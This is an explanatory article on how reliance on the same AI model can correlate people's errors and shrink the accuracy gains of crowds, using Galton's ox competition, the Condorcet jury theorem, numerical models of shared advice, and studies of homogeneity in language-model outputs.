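# Do people who use the same AI model still reach independent conclusions?

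## What is independence of conclusions, and why does a crowd need it?

The conclusions that members of a group reach on the same question are independent if, given the true answer, knowing one member's error doesn't help predict another's. Independence matters when someone relies on many judgments together, as when a jury votes or an economist averages household forecasts of inflation. It also matters when a hospital asks a second doctor to read a scan, because a second reading that repeats the mistakes of the first adds little.

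Independence of conclusions is a concept from statistics and from research on the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average or majority judgment to be more accurate than most of its members. It has become a question about AI because many people now consult the same few models. Each person may treat a model's answer sensibly and still make the same errors as its other users.

### A crowd and an ox

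The standard example is a competition at a livestock show in the west of England, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Nature* in 1907. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the entry cards and found 787 that he could use. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used his worksheets to correct small slips in his published figures. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 lb, and the average of all the estimates matched that to the pound. The middle estimate was 1,208 lb, and the individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb.

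A person's *conclusion* is the answer she ends with, here the number on her card. Her *error* is the conclusion minus the truth, so a guess of 1,250 lb has an error of +53 lb. An *aggregate* is a single answer computed from everybody's conclusions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes the usual rules, which are the mean, the median, and the most frequent answer (the majority's answer on a yes-or-no question). It also notes that the median, which Galton used, is robust to outliers. A few absurd entries of zero or a million pounds would have changed it much less than the mean.

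*Crowd error* is the distance between the aggregate and the truth. For Galton's crowd, it was zero using the mean and 11 lb using the median. *Dispersion* is how much the conclusions differ from one another. One measure of it is the standard deviation, here 62 lb.

*Error correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how much two people's errors rise and fall together across a set of questions. Suppose a woman and a man each estimate the weights of a hundred animals. If she tends to guess too high on the same animals he does, ρ is positive. If her errors don't help predict his, ρ is zero. Guesses about a single ox are not enough to measure ρ, however many people make them.

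### Independent thinking, disagreement and independent errors

In ordinary speech, an independent person is one who makes up her own mind, but her errors can still correlate with other people's. For example, two careful readers who have never met can each consult the same faulty almanac, weigh it against what they already know, and reach the same wrong answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways, so their decisions may correlate.

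Disagreement is different from independence. An observer can see it without knowing the truth, which makes it easy to measure and easy to read too much into. If every card at Galton's show had carried a figure 100 lb higher, the dispersion would still have been 62 lb, but the average would have been 100 lb wrong. A *shared shift* moves everyone's answers in the same direction, and when it moves them all by the same amount, as here, no measure of dispersion can detect it. Agreement is not a bad sign in itself, either. If a thousand adults were asked how many days there are in a week, nearly all would give the same answer, and the crowd would lose nothing by agreeing because the answer is correct.

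The definition mentions the truth because knowledge alone makes competent people's answers correlate. For example, they all guess a higher weight for an ox than for a sheep. Shared mistakes show up only in what remains after subtracting the truth from each answer.

The definition also conditions only on the truth. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) explains that statistical models of crowds often treat people who share an information source as independent after accounting for that source. Users of one AI model might well pass that weaker test, since their remaining quirks may be unrelated after accounting for what the model told them. But their errors relative to the truth can still correlate, because each includes part of the model's error, and these errors determine how accurate their average can be.

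### How much a crowd loses

Suppose n people answer a question. Their errors have the same average b (a shared bias, such as a habit of guessing high), the same variance σ², and the same correlation ρ between any two people. The expected squared error of their mean is then

b² + σ² × [1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n]

The variance of a sum of n errors is the sum of n individual variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each ρσ². Dividing the sum of errors by n to get the mean divides its variance by n², which gives the second term. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged because every member shares it.

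When ρ is zero, the second term is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the crowd grows. This is what people mean when they say that errors cancel out. When ρ is above zero, the term shrinks only toward ρσ², because part of the error is common to every answer and adding more answers doesn't reduce it.

A more intuitive way to express the loss is to ask how many independent people would produce a mean with the same variance. Setting σ²/m equal to the second term and solving for m gives the *effective number of judgments*:

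n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people count as only about five independent people, and so do a million. Small correlations matter most in large crowds. Nobody comparing two individuals would notice a ρ of 0.01, and ten people with that correlation still count as nine, but a thousand count as only 91. The formula accounts only for variance, so a crowd with a high effective number can still share a large bias b. It also assumes that everyone's errors have the same variance. If they do, the average correlation over all pairs can be used as ρ, even when some pairs are more correlated than others.

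Researchers have recently applied the formula to panels of language models that grade or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had a mean error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6. In *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations near 0.5 put the ceiling at about two independent judges, which supported the choice of a panel of only three. Those correlations are between the judges' scores, not their errors, so they presumably reflect in part that the judges all recognised good answers. The figures from these panels do not carry over to people who consult a model, but they show that correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 can occur among judges that answer separately.

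### When lost dispersion does harm

A second formula connects dispersion with accuracy. For any set of numerical estimates and any true value,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − dispersion

where dispersion is now the variance of the estimates, the square of the standard deviation. Scott Page gave this identity the name "diversity prediction theorem". It is plain algebra and holds for every crowd, independent or not. In Galton's case the mean had no error, so the average individual squared error and the variance were the same number, about 3,831.

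Under this identity, more disagreement helps a crowd only if it raises the diversity of estimates by more than it raises average individual error. If everyone added random noise to their estimates, both would rise together, and a large crowd would be no better off. In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) explain that when both fall, the crowd gains if diversity falls more slowly than average individual error, and otherwise gets worse.

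A hypothetical version of the ox competition shows both outcomes. Suppose every entrant consulted the same adviser, whose estimate was 20 lb too high, and moved four-fifths of the way from their own guess to the adviser's (a *weight on advice* of 0.8). The standard deviation of the guesses would fall from 62 lb to 12 lb. The typical individual error, measured as the root of the average squared error, would fall from 62 lb to 20 lb, so entrants as a group would have good reason to be pleased with the adviser. But the crowd's mean would go from exactly right to 16 lb too high. The average squared individual error would fall by 3,422 and the variance of the guesses by 3,678. The difference, 256, is the square of the crowd's 16 lb error.

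If the crowd had instead started out guessing 40 lb too high on average, the same adviser and the same weight would have brought its mean down to 24 lb too high. Dispersion would have fallen by the same amount as before, but this crowd would have improved, because its individual errors fell by more than the dispersion did. A fall in dispersion alone therefore doesn't show whether a crowd has become more or less accurate.

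Atwell and Twyman give a more realistic example. A graduate school asks several evaluators to rate applicants, who submit test scores, transcripts, letters and personal statements. Test scores predict success, so an evaluator who uses them may well judge better than one with no guide. But if every evaluator relies on the scores alone, the committee loses the information in the rest of the application, and pooling the ratings no longer makes up for what the scores miss.

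### Yes-or-no questions

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, is the corresponding result for choices between two answers, where there is nothing to average. In its simple form, it assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters err independently. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%.

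Both conditions matter. If 101 independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, because independence amplifies whatever tendency the voters have. If all 101 voters copy one source that is right 60% of the time, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy drops from 98% to 60%. No single voter's record would show the change. In this example, 98% is the *independence benchmark*, the accuracy a majority would have if its members kept their individual accuracy and erred independently. If voters follow the source only some of the time, the majority's accuracy depends on how often they do so, and calculating it takes a more elaborate theorem.

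Correlated errors on yes-or-no questions show up as an excess of questions that everybody gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models on the panel gave the wrong label on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If the models had erred independently, the expected number would have been below one.

### What happened when people saw each other's estimates

Psychologists and network scientists studied the loss of independence long before AI models were widely used, mostly by letting people see one another's answers. Two experiments central to the debate appear to reach opposite conclusions.

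Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students at ETH Zürich into groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Between rounds they saw nothing, the average of the group's last estimates, or every member's estimates. The experimenters paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

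Some guesses were so high that the arithmetic mean of the first guesses on the murder question was 838, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean, in this case 174. On this scale, seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the spread of guesses but did not significantly reduce the crowd's error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. A range built outward from the middle guess had to extend about one person further on each side to include the truth than in groups without feedback. Meanwhile, the students became more confident.

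The word "undermine" in the title slightly overstates these results. If dispersion falls and crowd error stays the same, the identity above implies that individual errors must have fallen, and Becker cites another researcher's reanalysis of the same data that found this. The students did learn something from each other, but the narrow range and high confidence would mislead anyone who took them as signs of accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also describes the finding as surprising, because earlier work on the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, had found that feedback improved accuracy.

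*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment in which the crowd itself did improve. Becker's dissertation gives the details. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online, showed them pictures and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the number of candies in a jar. Of these people, 1,040 were in networks of 40 and revised their first estimate twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of neighbours, while in a centralised network one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. A control group of 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

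Over 13 trials with decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43% and average individual error by 23%. The error of the group mean fell by 10% and that of the median by 12%. In the control groups, the standard deviation and individual error each fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so practice does not explain the gain. Becker and colleagues favour the explanation that people with more accurate first estimates revised them less, so the other members' estimates moved toward theirs, and the group mean did too.

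The centralised networks showed no reliable gain in accuracy. The crowd's estimates moved toward the central person's. When that person's first estimate was on the same side of the group mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19%.

Becker's simulations suggest that Lorenz's groups were too few and too small to reveal a gain of this size, which would reconcile the two studies. But a second experiment in the same dissertation, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce the improvement in the group mean, although individuals again became more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of network structure depends on how the first estimates were distributed.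 Influence between people usually makes individuals more accurate and narrows the range of their estimates, but it does not always make the crowd more accurate.

### A source outside the crowd

When many people consult the same AI model in private, the influence comes from outside the group, unlike in these experiments. Becker and colleagues start from a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average their own estimate with those of their neighbours. If everyone has equal influence, the group settles on the mean of its original estimates, so dispersion disappears but the mean stays as accurate as it was. An AI model's answer does not come from averaging the private estimates of the people who ask it. When they all move toward that answer, their mean moves too, and the model's error enters the mean in proportion to the weight they give the answer. The closest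 human parallel is the central person in a centralised network, whose influence could make the crowd more or less accurate.

People relied on shared sources of information before AI models. Atwell and Twyman discuss search engines, business dashboards and voter guides, which steer many people toward the same information. Their experiments suggest that a crowd can still be accurate if its members can choose their sources. In one experiment, 947 people predicted US inflation, and in another, 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. Crowds were more accurate when their members chose among several decision aids than when they received the same aids at random. Choice helped because people used different aids and made different errors, so the advantage disappears if everyone picks the same aid.

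A less familiar problem is that people who ask the same AI model can't easily see the influence they share. The students in Zürich knew that the numbers on their screens came from other students, so they could discount their later agreement. Someone who asks an AI model a question alone sees only her own conversation. If she compares notes with a colleague who asked the same model and they agree, neither has an obvious reason to suspect that the model gave them both the same opinion.

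## Can every user's judgment look intact while the population converges?

It can. In a small numerical model, 1,000 people each estimate a quantity, ask the same AI about it, and move part of the way toward its answer. None of them copies the answer, and each becomes more accurate on average. Yet the mean of their final estimates is much less accurate than the mean of their first estimates.

### A model of shared advice

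Each person's first estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10. These errors are independent and average zero, so the users share no bias at this stage. The AI's answer has an error with a standard deviation of 6, which makes it more accurate than a typical person's estimate. The AI's errors also average zero over many questions and are independent of the users' errors, but on any one question, everybody who asks receives the same error. Each user then moves 30% of the way from her first estimate to the AI's answer, a weight on advice (w) of 0.3.

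In experiments where people revise an estimate after receiving advice, they typically give the advice an average weight of 0.3, according to Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. So 0.3 may be low for AI advice, and a higher weight would increase the crowd's loss.

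After taking the advice, a user's error is

0.7 × her first error + 0.3 × the AI's error

The two errors are unrelated, so her expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

0.7² × 10² + 0.3² × 6² = 49 + 3.24 = 52.24

Without the AI it was 100, so she has nearly halved it.

Averaging all 1,000 conclusions divides the users' part of the expected squared error by 1,000, from 49 to 0.049, because their own errors are independent. The AI's part stays at 3.24 because its error is the same in every conclusion. The crowd squared error (the expected square of the mean's error) is therefore about 3.3, compared with 100/1,000, or 0.1, for the first estimates.

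The AI's error accounts for only 6% of each user's expected squared error, but for more than 98% of the crowd's. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) describes the general problem that a simple average of judgments gives too much weight to the information the judges share.

The error correlation between two users is the shared part of their squared error divided by the total, which is 3.24/52.24, or about 0.06. By the effective-number formula, even that small correlation makes these 1,000 users equivalent to only about 16 independent people of the same accuracy. Thirty people who had never consulted the AI would have done about as well.

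Adding users would hardly help, because the crowd's squared error can't fall below 3.24. Dietrich and List prove a similar limit for the median. If people share evidence that usually helps but sometimes misleads them, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability typically has an upper limit below certainty.

Small groups, however, gain from the AI. For ten people, crowd squared error falls from 10 to 8.1, because averaging ten unaided judgments doesn't remove much of their individual error. The advice starts to increase the error at 16 people. A committee could therefore correctly find that the AI improves its decisions, even though the same advice could make a survey of thousands less accurate.

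The weight matters too:

| Weight on advice | Individual squared error | Crowd squared error, 1,000 users | Error correlation | Effective number of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 52.2 | 3.3 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 9.0 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 0.74 | 26.5 | 19.5 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 1 | 1 |

A user who cares only about her own accuracy should give the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.74, or 100/(100 + 36), which minimizes the expected squared error of the combined estimate. But if everyone did this, the crowd's average would be little more accurate than one user's estimate. Training people to rely on the AI as much as its accuracy warrants would therefore make this crowd's average less accurate.

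Real people don't all move toward the AI's answer by the same fraction. Love and colleagues had 89 participants estimate the proportions of two colours in a display and then revise their estimates after seeing a machine's recommendation. Simple averaging described most participants best, but the researchers warn that an average weight of 0.3 can also come from people who ignore the advice 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%. If 300 of the 1,000 users adopted the AI's answer and 700 ignored it, the average individual squared error would rise to 80.8. Crowd squared error would still be about 3.3, because the AI's error affects the mean in proportion to the average weight.

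In an experiment on pension portfolios, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most participants moved in the recommended direction, kept considerable weight on their initial judgment, and often made further adjustments that the AI hadn't suggested. These adjustments make users look more independent and spread their answers out more. But if each person's adjustments are unrelated to everyone else's, they average out in a large crowd and leave the AI's effect on the average unchanged.

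### Why tests of individual users miss the loss

In a second version of the model, each user receives a separately drawn answer. Each answer is as accurate as before, with an error whose standard deviation is 6, but the errors are now independent across users.

Each user still starts with the same kind of error, receives advice of the same quality and moves the same fraction of the way toward it. So her weight on advice, how often she switches, her accuracy and the quality of her reasons all have the same probability distribution as before. Her expected squared error is still 52.24. But the errors in the advice now cancel across users, so the crowd's squared error is 52.24/1,000, or about 0.05. That is half the crowd's squared error without AI, and about one-sixtieth of its squared error with the shared answer.

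A test that examines users one at a time therefore can't distinguish these two versions, however many users it includes. The versions have the same *marginal* distributions, which describe each user alone, but different *joint* distributions, which describe how users' errors occur together. To detect the difference, a researcher has to compare the errors of at least two people who asked the same AI the same question. If a study gives every participant a different question, the loss can't be detected even in the pooled data.

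In software, too, individual accuracy doesn't show how often errors coincide. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, study programs that infer what their teammates want or know and then act on it. If two inferences are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If they always err together, both are wrong 20% of the time, though each is still right 80% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that when the effects of wrong inferences interact, two systems can have identical accuracy on every inference, yet one does good on balance and the other does harm. Their proof assumes that being right about everything helps and being wrong about everything hurts.

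Shared errors are sometimes less harmful than independent ones, however. If a plan needs two inferences to be right, and each is wrong 20% of the time, it fails 36% of the time when the errors are independent but only 20% of the time when they always occur together. Shared errors do harm when one judgment is supposed to make up for another's mistake, as in an average or a second opinion.

In people, too, shared error can rise or fall when individual accuracy improves. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared groups on 15 cases that everyone diagnosed without help. Participants in one group that had trained with AI were right 82.4% of the time on average, against 77.8% for a control group that had never had AI help. Yet the trained group's committee fell slightly further below its independence benchmark, by 5.8 percentage points against 5.3. Another group, which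 had used AI on the 15 preceding cases, had the highest individual accuracy, 87.7%, and the smallest shortfall, 2.6 points. Both AI groups' committees were still more accurate than the control group's, so the first group's larger shortfall only reduced its gain.

### When everyone checks the same argument

An AI usually gives reasons along with its answer, and a careful user can check them. Checking helps her catch errors, but it doesn't make her remaining errors independent of other users' errors.

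Suppose an AI writes an argument on each of 100 questions. Ten of the arguments contain a subtle flaw, which a competent reader misses 80% of the time. On the other 90, a reader goes wrong only 2% of the time. Each reader is wrong on 9.8% of the questions, which is a respectable record. If three readers with that record erred independently, all three would be wrong on about 0.1% of the questions. Instead, all three are wrong on 5.1%, more than fifty times as many, and almost all of those questions had a flawed argument.

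Each reader checked the argument without influence from the others and could explain it well in her own words, because all but one of its steps are sound. An examiner who assessed each reader separately would judge all three competent. If they had instead received separately written arguments, with subtle flaws on different questions, each reader's own record would have been no different, but all three would rarely have been wrong on the same question.

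Beaumaster and Schrater prove more generally that if readers err independently on each item, but some items are harder than others, the chance that all of them are wrong about an item is higher than their average error rate would imply. Software engineers had already seen this problem when programs that separate teams wrote independently tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Persuasive explanations can mislead enough people to change a majority. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) had participants judge ten health-related statements before and after seeing AI feedback, which was deliberately wrong for five of them. Feedback that gave only a verdict of true or false changed no majority. Explanations that were visibly inconsistent or short on detail changed one. Plausible explanations turned the majority from right to wrong on all three statements it had judged correctly beforehand. The experiment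 doesn't show how often this happens, because three statements are too few and the feedback was made wrong by design.

It may matter whether people share an answer or only a method. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. After adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy, they found that people who had received the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. The organisers assigned training at random but may not have assigned teams that way, so the result for teammates could have causes other than seeing each other's forecasts. The findings are at least consistent with the idea that an AI could teach many people one method without giving them the same errors, provided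 they apply it to their own information.

### What if people already share a bias?

So far the unaided users have shared no bias. The combined judgment of a large crowd of such people is almost perfect, which makes the AI look worse than it may be. As Atwell and Twyman point out, if a group has no error to begin with, a decision aid can only harm it.

Real crowds often share an error. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) argues that a crowd's estimate has a systematic error, which depends on some typical belief within the group. Beaumaster and Schrater found shared errors in three large sets of human judgments. Three people were all wrong about an image 39 times as often as independent people of the same accuracy would be. For judgments of emotion in video clips and for forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective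 Information Acquisition* (2026) found that, in the groups it studied, the bias members shared at the start was the clearest predictor of poor performance, even after controlling for each person's own bias.

Treating independence as the ideal also faces a more general objection. Crooked Timber's *Collective Wisdom* (2011) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who observes that if averaging independent guesses explained collective success, scientists would make faster progress by not reading each other's papers. Shared information, including an AI's answer, can correct ignorance that people have in common, and the model has to allow for that.

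To add a shared bias, suppose that on each question everyone's first estimate is off by a common amount. This amount varies from question to question and averages zero, with a standard deviation of c, and for now it has nothing to do with the AI's error. A large unaided crowd then has a squared error of c², since averaging removes almost everything else. After the advice, 0.7 of the shared bias remains and 0.3 of the AI's error joins it. Using w for the weight and M for the AI's mean squared error, the crowd squared error becomes

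(1 − w)² × c² + w² × M

This is lower than c² when

M < c² × (2 − w)/w

With w at 0.3, the advice does harm only when the AI's mean squared error exceeds about 5.7 times the square of the crowd's bias. An adviser can be considerably less accurate than the crowd's average and still improve it, because the crowd moves only part of the way and the two errors are unrelated. In the example M is 36, so the advice helps when c is above about 2.5.

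When c = 8, a large unaided crowd has a squared error of 64, and using the AI lowers it to 31.4 + 3.2, or 34.6. Individuals' squared error also falls, from 164 to 83.6. The error correlation between users rises slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, so the crowd is less independent even though it is much more accurate. If each user had received a separately drawn answer, the crowd's squared error would have been 31.4. Here too, sharing one answer increases the error, but by less than correcting the bias reduces it.

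Atwell and Twyman's experiments, whose decision aids were not AI, include crowds with large biases. Their candy bowl held 488 candies, but people without an aid guessed 313 on average. That error is about 8.7 when rescaled so that the spread of individual guesses is 10, as in the model. On the same scale, the error for the inflation forecasts is about 5.1. Both are well above 2.5, so both crowds could gain from a reasonably accurate shared adviser.

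In the candy experiment, Atwell and Twyman assigned 133 people an aid that gave the volume of the bowl and of a single candy. The group's average estimate rose to 510, and its squared error fell from 30,685 to 463. But the average squared error of individual estimates rose from 71,537 to 87,076, presumably because some people made large calculation mistakes. Anyone judging the aid by individual accuracy would have rejected it, even though it made the group's average much more accurate.

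The inflation results were mixed. The true figure was 6.8%, and people without an aid predicted 5.1% on average. Two other groups each received a single shared aid. The group that read a Federal Reserve summary averaged 6.6%, which almost eliminated the crowd's error. The group that saw price trends for food, energy and other commodities averaged 11.3%, which raised the crowd's squared error from 2.75 to 19.8.

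### Does the AI err in the same direction as people?

The break-even condition assumes that the AI's error is unrelated to the bias people already share. If an AI has learned a common misconception from human writing, its answer may pull people further in the direction they were already wrong, or fail to pull them back. The table gives the squared error of a large crowd at w = 0.3 for the two extreme cases, in which the AI's error is proportional to the crowd's bias and always in the same direction or always in the opposite direction.

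| Shared bias c | Without the AI | AI errs in the same direction | AI's error is unrelated | AI errs in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 64 | 54.8 | 34.6 | 14.4 |

Whether shared advice hurts a large crowd depends on c, the error its members already had in common, and on whether the AI errs in the same direction. If it does, the advice makes the crowd more accurate only when c is above 6, the typical size of the AI's own error. If the AI errs in the opposite direction, a c of about 1.1 is enough. At c = 4, two equally accurate AIs can therefore have opposite effects on the crowd. Even the AI that harms the crowd makes individuals more accurate, reducing their expected squared error from 116 to 70.

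There is little direct evidence about the direction of the AI's errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the biases of three language models with those of human forecasters on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the human and AI biases had a similar pattern across topics (correlation 0.87). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. If so, the same-direction column is closer to the truth than the others. But the correlation rests on only five topic categories and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On later questions it was −0.28, which could easily be chance with so few categories. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are also now old.

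Spiro also looked at 179 questions that were open before and after the release, and found no clear sign that the human forecasts had moved toward the models' answers by more than the true outcomes explained. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The site's combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so its forecasters had less reason than most people to follow an AI's advice.

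## Does one model give all its users the same conclusion, and do rival models differ?

The example in the last section assumed that everyone who asks the AI a question receives the same answer. In practice, two people who ask a chatbot the same question rarely get the same text, and sometimes they get opposite answers. But when researchers put the same questions to one model many times, most of its errors recur, and rival companies' models share many of them. Nearly all of this evidence is about what models write, not what people conclude after reading it.

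### Why two users get different answers

One model can give its users different answers partly because of chance. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely candidates. The software picks separately for each user, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer.

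People also ask about the same thing in different words, with different details and in different languages. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard (now Gemini) answered questions about Vladimir Putin in English but declined to answer them in Russian.

Finally, a chatbot may have stored information about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT can draw on facts a user asked it to remember, insights from past chats, and instructions that apply to every conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the beliefs a model expresses can change as it accumulates conversation and reading material.

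Random variation doesn't necessarily make users' errors independent. Suppose users adopt a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and those answers are right 70% of the time overall. Let p be the chance of a right answer on a particular question. Two users receive separate draws, so their errors are related only because p differs between questions. The error correlation is then

ρ = variance of p across questions / (0.7 × 0.3)

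| Chance of a right answer | Error correlation | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 100% |
| 95% on six questions in ten, 32.5% on the other four | 0.45 | 60% |
| 100% on seven questions in ten, 0% on the other three | 1 | 70% |

A single user would do equally well with any of these models. In the middle case, a majority vote among many users does worse than one user, because the vote almost always matches the model's most common answer, which is wrong on four questions in ten.

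### How much one model's answers have in common

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and had one true and one false answer.

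The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty were worth about 1.5. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.70 means that when one user gets a wrong answer, the next has a 79% chance of getting one too. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

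The copies could see the market price before they bet, which might have made their bets more alike. But the correlation was almost the same among copies that answered alone, averaging 0.68 across four small models.

The answers overlap partly because every copy of a model has the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine its probabilities. Preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly, adds to the overlap by concentrating probability on fewer answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this step. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so each user got better answers even though users' errors became more alike.

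Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, which suggests that users' own instructions could separate their answers somewhat. Even with different roles, the ten copies were equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

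These experiments measured models, not people. TruthfulQA may also inflate the correlation, because its questions target misconceptions that models probably learned from similar text.

### Different words, same conclusion

Two answers can differ in their wording, their reasons or their conclusion, but a vote or an average reflects only the conclusions. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave only Euclid's classical proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Students who see only one proof miss other techniques but still reach the right conclusion, and the choice of physicist has no right answer.

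*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity between answers, also used requests without a right answer. It put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Each response was converted into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and pairs of responses were scored for similarity, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

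For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also scored randomly paired responses, mostly to different requests, and got between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline makes the convergence look too large, because any two texts on the same topic will resemble each other. They found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but the score is only a modest guide to whether two responses express the same idea.

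When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. Across twelve topics, asking for originality reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

No one knows whether people would do better. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of responses from people for comparison, but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

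### Is a chatbot narrower than a web search?

Factual claims are closer to conclusions than metaphors are. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompts for each topic. They used software to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning. They then calculated how many equally common claims would be as diverse as the actual mix, in which a few claims appear very often and many appear rarely.

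By this measure, GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 2,621, while the top web pages from a Google search, up to 40 per topic, scored 3,110. No model matched the search results, although in most model families newer versions produced more diverse claims than older ones. Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Giving models web pages to draw on raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600.

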